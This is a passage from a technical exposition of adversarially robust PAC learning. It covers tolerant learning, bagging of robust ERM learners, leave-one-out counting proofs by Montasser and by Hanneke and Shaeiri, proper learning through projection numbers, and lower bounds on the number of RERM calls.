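Noise of this kind has a large effect in online learning. Without it, thresholds are not online learnable, because an adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the threshold and declare the prediction wrong. If random noise moves each input, the adversary can no longer place inputs exactly at these midpoints, and the learner's excess mistakes again depend on v.

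In robust learning, the smoothed adversary chooses a point z in U(x), and a random point from W(z) then replaces z. Learning against this adversary is not quite the same as tolerant learning, although Ashtiani and colleagues describe them as exactly the same problem. If h mislabels 40% of every W(z), the smoothed adversary succeeds 40% of the time, while the majority vote makes no mistakes. The benchmark also differs, since in tolerant learning a classifier has to be right on every point of V(x), not just on most points of each W(z). In both settings, an adversary cannot benefit from a mistake on a tiny region.

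Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, use a gap between what the learner and the benchmark must get right in online learning, without adding noise to the inputs. The learner has to be right only at each input, while the benchmark classifier has to be right at every point within distance g of it. In the notation of tolerant learning, U(x) contains only x, and V(x) is the ball of radius g around x.

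Their bound comes from a finite set of N points such that every input is within g of one of them. H can label these points in at most about (eN/v)^v ways. The learner can treat each labelling as an expert, predict with the label of a nearby point and give less weight to experts that have been wrong. Over T rounds, it is expected to make at most

√(T·v·ln(eN/v))

more mistakes than the benchmark. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 with g = 0.01, 50 points are enough. In 10,000 rounds, the learner then makes at most about 222 more mistakes than the benchmark on average, whereas without a gap no bound below a constant share of the rounds is possible.

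As with RERM-and-Discretize, the bound depends on the size of the finite set only through its logarithm, which for a unit ball grows in proportion to d. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy show that this dependence is unavoidable in online learning by constructing, for every metric space, a class for which no learner can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. No such lower bound holds for tolerant PAC learning, where the bounds depended on d and γ only because of how they were proved.

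## 2026: the same sample complexity without a gap

Two preprints from 2026 removed the dual VC dimension v* from the bound on the number of examples without using a gap. Montasser posted the first in August, with a bound of order v/ε for the realizable case. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri posted optimal bounds for both the realizable and the agnostic case, which they say they obtained independently. All three disclose substantial help from language models. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to develop several ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT and Fable. The central proof of the September paper is short enough to check by hand.

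### Many RERMs and one vote

Both learners use bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging runs the same training algorithm many times on random samples of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), Larsen proved that in ordinary realizable learning, bagging needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best possible learner.

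In the robust version, RERM takes the place of ordinary training. Montasser's learner repeats three steps about v* + log(1/δ) times:

1. Pick a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, and keep only the first t of the m training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on the result.

Hanneke and Shaeiri use what they call binomial bagging, which forms random subsets of the training data by keeping each example independently with probability 1/2. The output is the majority vote of the classifiers trained on these subsets. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples, which is far too slow to use but easier to analyse.

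### Why few RERMs fail at the same perturbation

In the 2019 examples, a single RERM can have a large robust error however many training examples it gets. A vote of RERMs is wrong at a perturbation only if at least half of them are wrong at that same perturbation, and Montasser shows that this is rare.

Suppose first that an adversary must choose a perturbation φ(x) for every input x before the learner draws its sample. The problem is then ordinary, non-robust learning with the points φ(x) as inputs. In the realizable case, RERM labels every perturbation of its training inputs correctly, including φ(x), so it makes no training errors in this problem. By the classical theory, its average error at φ(x) on new examples is of order v/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

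The real adversary sees the classifier first and can look for a perturbation at which it fails. Against a single RERM, this makes φ depend on the sample, so the argument no longer applies. But the vote of the RERMs from all possible samples, each weighted by its probability, does not depend on any particular sample. The adversary's best choice for each x is the perturbation that the largest share of RERMs mislabels. This defines a single fixed φ, so the argument applies. If on average 2% of RERMs mislabel this worst perturbation, then by Markov's inequality at most 4% of examples have a perturbation that at least half of the RERMs mislabel.

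To avoid the logarithmic factor, Montasser works with the square of the share, which is the probability that two RERMs trained on independent samples both mislabel φ(x). Recent work on ordinary learning shows that the average of this square is at most a constant times v/m.

A learner has only one sample, so Montasser treats its n examples as the whole distribution and draws new samples from them. A RERM is always right on the examples it was trained on, so the vote has to be tested on examples its members were not trained on. Each resampled data set omits a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If half of the RERMs trained without the example mislabel some perturbation of it, then at least 18% of all the RERMs do. By the argument above, this can happen for only on the order of v examples, however large n is.

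This is a leave-one-out bound. If the learner leaves out each example in turn and trains on the others, the resulting votes make robust errors on at most order v of the n left-out examples. A left-out example comes from the same distribution as a new one, so the expected robust error is at most of order v/n.

### Counting the left-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their leave-one-out bound for binomial bagging by elementary counting. They show that if some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the m examples, the votes are wrong on at most 60v left-out examples. The proof has six steps:

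1. Leave out each example i in turn, and let the RERMs from all subsets of the other examples vote. Suppose this vote makes a robust error on q of the m left-out examples. For each of these, fix one perturbation z_i in U(x_i) that the vote mislabels.
2. Half of the 2^m subsets of the full sample omit example i. The vote of their RERMs is wrong at z_i, so at least half of them mislabel it. This is at least a quarter of all 2^m RERMs. On average, a RERM therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q points.
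3. At least 1/16 of the RERMs mislabel q/5 points or more. If fewer did, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.
4. By Sauer's lemma, H can label the q fixed points in at most (eq/v)^v ways if q is at least v. So some single labelling with at least q/5 errors must come from at least 2^m/(16·(eq/v)^v) different subsets.
5. A RERM whose subset contains example i is right on all of U(x_i), including z_i. Every subset that leads to this labelling must therefore omit all the examples whose z_i it gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets qualify.
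6. Comparing the last two steps gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side of this inequality grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. The inequality fails for v = 1 and q = 60, where the left side is 4096 and the right side is about 2610. It also fails for every larger v once q reaches 60v. For v = 10, it already fails at q = 349, so at most 348 left-out examples are misclassified instead of 600.

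The proof uses the adversary only in step 1, which takes one perturbation for each misclassified example. It then counts the ways to label these q points, as in the 2021 work on labelling a batch of inputs that the adversary has already changed. It never counts labellings of whole perturbation sets, so the sets can be infinite and their dimension does not matter.

With v = 10 and 10,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most about 3.5%. The difference from proper learning is clearest on the 2019 class of VC dimension 1 with 30,000 inputs. After 10,000 examples, every proper learner's error, averaged over the possible distributions, is at least 1/4, while the expected error of binomial bagging is at most 60/10,001, or 0.6%.

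### From an average to a guarantee

PAC learning requires a low error with probability at least 1−δ, which a low expected error does not ensure. For example, a learner with an expected error of 1% could be wrong on half of all inputs for one training set in fifty.

Both preprints deal with this by training on growing parts of the sample, a technique that Aden-Ali and others published in 2023. Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and test the result on example t + 1. Given the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to be the test example, so the test fails with probability at most 60v/(t + 1). Over all values of t, the expected number of failures is at most about 83v in 3m/4 tests.

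Concentration inequalities then show that, with probability at least 1−δ, the average robust error of these classifiers is of order (v + log(1/δ))/m. The learner returns their majority vote. This vote is wrong at a perturbation only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong there, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

The number of examples that suffices is therefore of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case,

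for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. These are the classical bounds for learning without an adversary, so no learner can improve on them for all perturbation sets by more than a constant factor.

For the running example, the 2019 results placed the leading factor between 10 and 20,470, and the theorem shows that it is 10. Montasser notes that the theorem also confirms the conjecture from *Adversarially Robust Learning* that its complexity measure is at most of order v. Finding a simple formula for the number of examples that a particular class needs with particular perturbation sets remains an open problem.

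The theorem is consistent with the result of Schmidt and others that robust learning on mixtures of Gaussians takes many more examples than ordinary learning. Halfspaces in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so ordinary learning on some other distribution requires more examples than the figure of about √d/log d for robust learning on the mixtures.

### When every classifier makes errors

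Montasser handles the agnostic case as the 2019 learner did, except that boosting now combines bagged votes. This adds a factor of log² m to the term containing v.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the logarithms by keeping each point's score, which is the share of RERMs that vote to label it 1. The realizable learner outputs 1 if the score is at least 1/2, but this threshold can double the error when no classifier is perfect.

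Suppose the RERMs agree on the correct label for all perturbations of 90% of inputs. On the other 10%, the adversary can find a perturbation that 51% of the RERMs mislabel. Averaged over all inputs, 5.1% of the RERMs are wrong, but the majority vote fails on all 10%. At the chosen perturbations, inputs with label 0 have a score of 0.51 and inputs with label 1 have a score of 0.49. Raising the threshold to 0.6 corrects all the errors on label 0, and lowering it to 0.4 corrects all the errors on label 1. One of these thresholds therefore has an error of at most 5%.

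In general, some threshold has an error close to the average share of wrong RERMs. The learner computes scores from the first two thirds of the sample, averaging them over parts of different lengths. It then uses the last third to choose the threshold with the fewest robust errors, which takes few examples because the threshold is a single number.

The proof must also show that the average share is close to opt(U). Let r be the fewest robust errors that any classifier in H makes on the full sample. If each example enters a random subset with probability 1/2, a classifier with r errors on the full sample makes r/2 on the subset on average, so the RERM trained on the subset makes at most r/2 there on average. The RERM could make more errors on the omitted examples, but coin tosses decide which examples these are, so a large difference would mean that H can fit random labels. The VC dimension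 limits the difference to order √(vm). The shares therefore total at most r plus a term of order √(vm). With v = 10, m = 10,000 and r = 500, the extra term is about 316, up to a constant factor.

A refinement of this argument, which disregards small shares, gives

err(output, U) ≤ opt(U) + C·(√(opt(U)·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m)

for some constant C. The extra error shrinks when the best classifier is nearly perfect. Leaving out C and δ, with v = 10, m = 10,000 and opt(U) = 1%, it is about 0.4%, while the general agnostic bound gives 3.2%.

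### The tolerant guarantee without geometry

Because opt(U) ≤ opt(V), these learners also satisfy the tolerant guarantee for every reference set V, with the same number of examples. Neither d nor γ appears in the bound. In the running example, the leading factor is 10, compared with 240 for the compression learner and 263 for RERM-and-Smooth. In 784 dimensions it is still 10, while the other two are about 18,800.

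The improvement remains when constants are included. With a million examples, the compression learner was guaranteed a robust error of at most 30% with 95% confidence. Binomial bagging has an expected error of at most 348 in a million, so by Markov's inequality its error is at most 0.7% with the same confidence. Binomial bagging also needs a weaker assumption, namely that some classifier is perfect on U.

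For the two points at −1 and +1 with r = 0.95, where the tolerant guarantee allowed an error of 1/2, binomial bagging with ten examples finds a perfect classifier in at least 98.8% of samples. One call to RERM on U finds one in 99.8%. Bagging does slightly worse because a point that appears only once in the sample is missing from half of the subsets.

Montasser also points out improvements that don't involve tolerance. If each perturbation set has at most k points, bagging removes the factor log k from the bound for a single call to RERM. For the images with 17^784 possible perturbations each, the leading factor falls from about 22,000 to 10. If the learner doesn't know the perturbation sets but has a perfect attack oracle, the bound on the number of queries becomes polynomial in v and v*, multiplied by a measure of how hard the class is to learn online, whereas the earlier bound was exponential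 in v and v*.

### Staying inside the class without a gap

The output of bagging generally lies outside H, as the 2019 impossibility result requires. For some classes, however, a member of H can replace the vote. For example, the vote of thresholds at 1, 2 and 5 is the threshold at 2.

Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number k_p to describe how well this works. It is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite list of classifiers from H, some classifier in H agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the list disagrees with it. For thresholds, k_p is 2, because the median threshold always equals the vote. If H and U are such that some classifier has robust error zero, and k_p is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of

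(v·k_p·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for any perturbation sets and without a gap. The learner runs RERM on all subsets, as before, and replaces the vote with a classifier from H that agrees with it wherever the definition requires. If this classifier mislabels a perturbation of a left-out example, at least a fraction 1/k_p of the RERMs that did not see the example must also mislabel it. The counting proof still works with this smaller fraction in place of one half.

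To get a high-probability guarantee, the learner tests several of the classifiers from different parts of the sample on held-out examples and returns the best one. It cannot take a second majority vote, because the result could fall outside H again.

With v = 10, the leading factor is about 14 for k_p = 2 and 230 for k_p = 10. The previous bound, which covered only ordinary learning, had k_p² in place of k_p, so its factor for k_p = 10 would be about 2300.

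The projection number is huge for the class on 300 inputs on which proper learners fail. If every classifier in this class votes once, the vote labels every point 1. Each of the roughly 4 × 10^81 classifiers labels 0 some points that all the others label 1, so no classifier in the class can replace the vote unless k is at least that number. For the combined class, which covers all sample sizes, k_p is infinite. It must also be infinite for the linear classifiers with boundaries near the origin, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that no proper learner can learn them for all perturbation sets.

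### The number of RERM calls

With bagging, the number of examples needed no longer depends on v*, but the amount of computation still does. A practical learner cannot run RERM on every subset, so it draws some at random. The vote of the resulting classifiers must be close to the vote over all subsets at every point at once, because the adversary can choose any perturbation after training. This takes on the order of v* runs of RERM, as in the 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues. But the leave-one-out argument does not involve counting the examples used to train each voter, so adding voters no longer increases the number of examples needed.

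For v = 10 and the largest possible v*, Montasser's learner makes on the order of 2047 calls. With 10,000 examples, the 2019 learner would need about 10^40 calls. The sampled version of binomial bagging needs on the order of v* calls for each of about 7500 values of t, or roughly 15 million calls. Montasser avoids repeating the calls for every t by drawing a new t for each call. For halfspaces v* = v, so about 10 calls are enough, up to constants. Montasser notes that v* is polynomial in v for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

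The calls are independent, so many computers can make them at the same time. Boosting, which the 2019 learner used, trains each classifier only after the previous one is finished. Neither preprint reports experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks reduces robust overfitting, in which further training lowers the robust error on the training data but raises it on new data.

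In ordinary learning, three calls can be enough, since work that Montasser cites shows that a majority vote of three independently trained classifiers is an optimal learner. Robust learning can require many more. For every v and every number m of examples, Montasser constructs a family of classes with dual dimension v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. Any learner that makes at most v* − 1 calls to RERM (2046 when v = 10) has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on at least one of these classes, even though that class contains a perfect classifier.

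The learner in this theorem may combine the returned classifiers in any way and has unlimited computing time. But it doesn't know which class in the family it faces and can get information about it only from training examples and RERM calls.

The smallest case, with v = 1 and v* = 3, shows why two calls are too few. At every point, all the classifiers agree except for at most one. Suppose RERM has returned f₁ and f₂. The space contains a point p at which only f₁ departs from the others and a point q at which only f₂ does:

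| Point | f₁ | f₂ | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two returned classifiers give the same outputs at p as at q, but the correct labels are 1 for p and 0 for q. A third classifier would determine both labels, because a majority vote of any three is correct at both points.

For v = 10, up to 1023 classifiers can depart from the others at any point. A learner with 2046 classifiers can therefore face two points that it cannot tell apart. The first 1023 classifiers depart from all the others at one point, and the remaining 1023 do so at the second. With 2047 different classifiers, the majority is right everywhere.

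The construction also has to prevent the learner from finding the answer in other ways. It makes the class so large that many classifiers fit all the training examples, so RERM is unlikely to return the perfect one. For v = 1 and ten examples, this takes about 1.8 × 10^38 classifiers. The space consists of many separate copies of the same set of points, each in its own random order. Most copies never occur in the training data, so the learner does not know which point in them is p and which is q. The returned classifiers could reveal something about the order, but a few calls return too little information to cover so many copies. On a new copy, the learner can do little better than guess, and its expected error is above 0.49.

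### Does the gap save the calls?

The two theorems concern different kinds of perturbation sets, so they do not show that the gap reduces the number of calls from 2047 to the single call RERM-and-Smooth makes. Montasser's sets are arbitrary collections of points with no distances between them, while RERM-and-Smooth relies on the volumes of balls.

A small change to Montasser's construction shows that a gap alone is not enough. Each point gets a twin that every classifier labels the same as the original. U(x) contains the original points, and V(x) contains those points and their twins, so V is strictly larger than U. The perfect classifier is also perfect on V. But the twins give the learner no new information, so any learner with 2046 calls still fails.

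RERM-and-Smooth needs only one call because the volumes of the balls limit the size of the finite nets in its proof. Montasser's perturbation sets are also finite, so one call on about v·log(k)/ε examples would be enough for any one of his classes. But he makes the sets larger as m grows, so that log k always exceeds m.

For balls in Euclidean space, the choice is therefore between more examples and more calls. The table uses the running example and the largest possible v*, and the figures leave out constants except for the 83 evaluations:

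| | RERM-and-Smooth | Montasser's bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | opt(V) | opt(U) |
| Leading factor in the number of examples | 263 | 10 |
| Calls to RERM | 1 | 2047 |
| Evaluations to label one input | 83 | 2047 |

The lower bound on calls does not cover balls in Euclidean space. Montasser's learner uses 2047 calls there, but a learner without a gap might need far fewer, and neither preprint establishes how many are needed.
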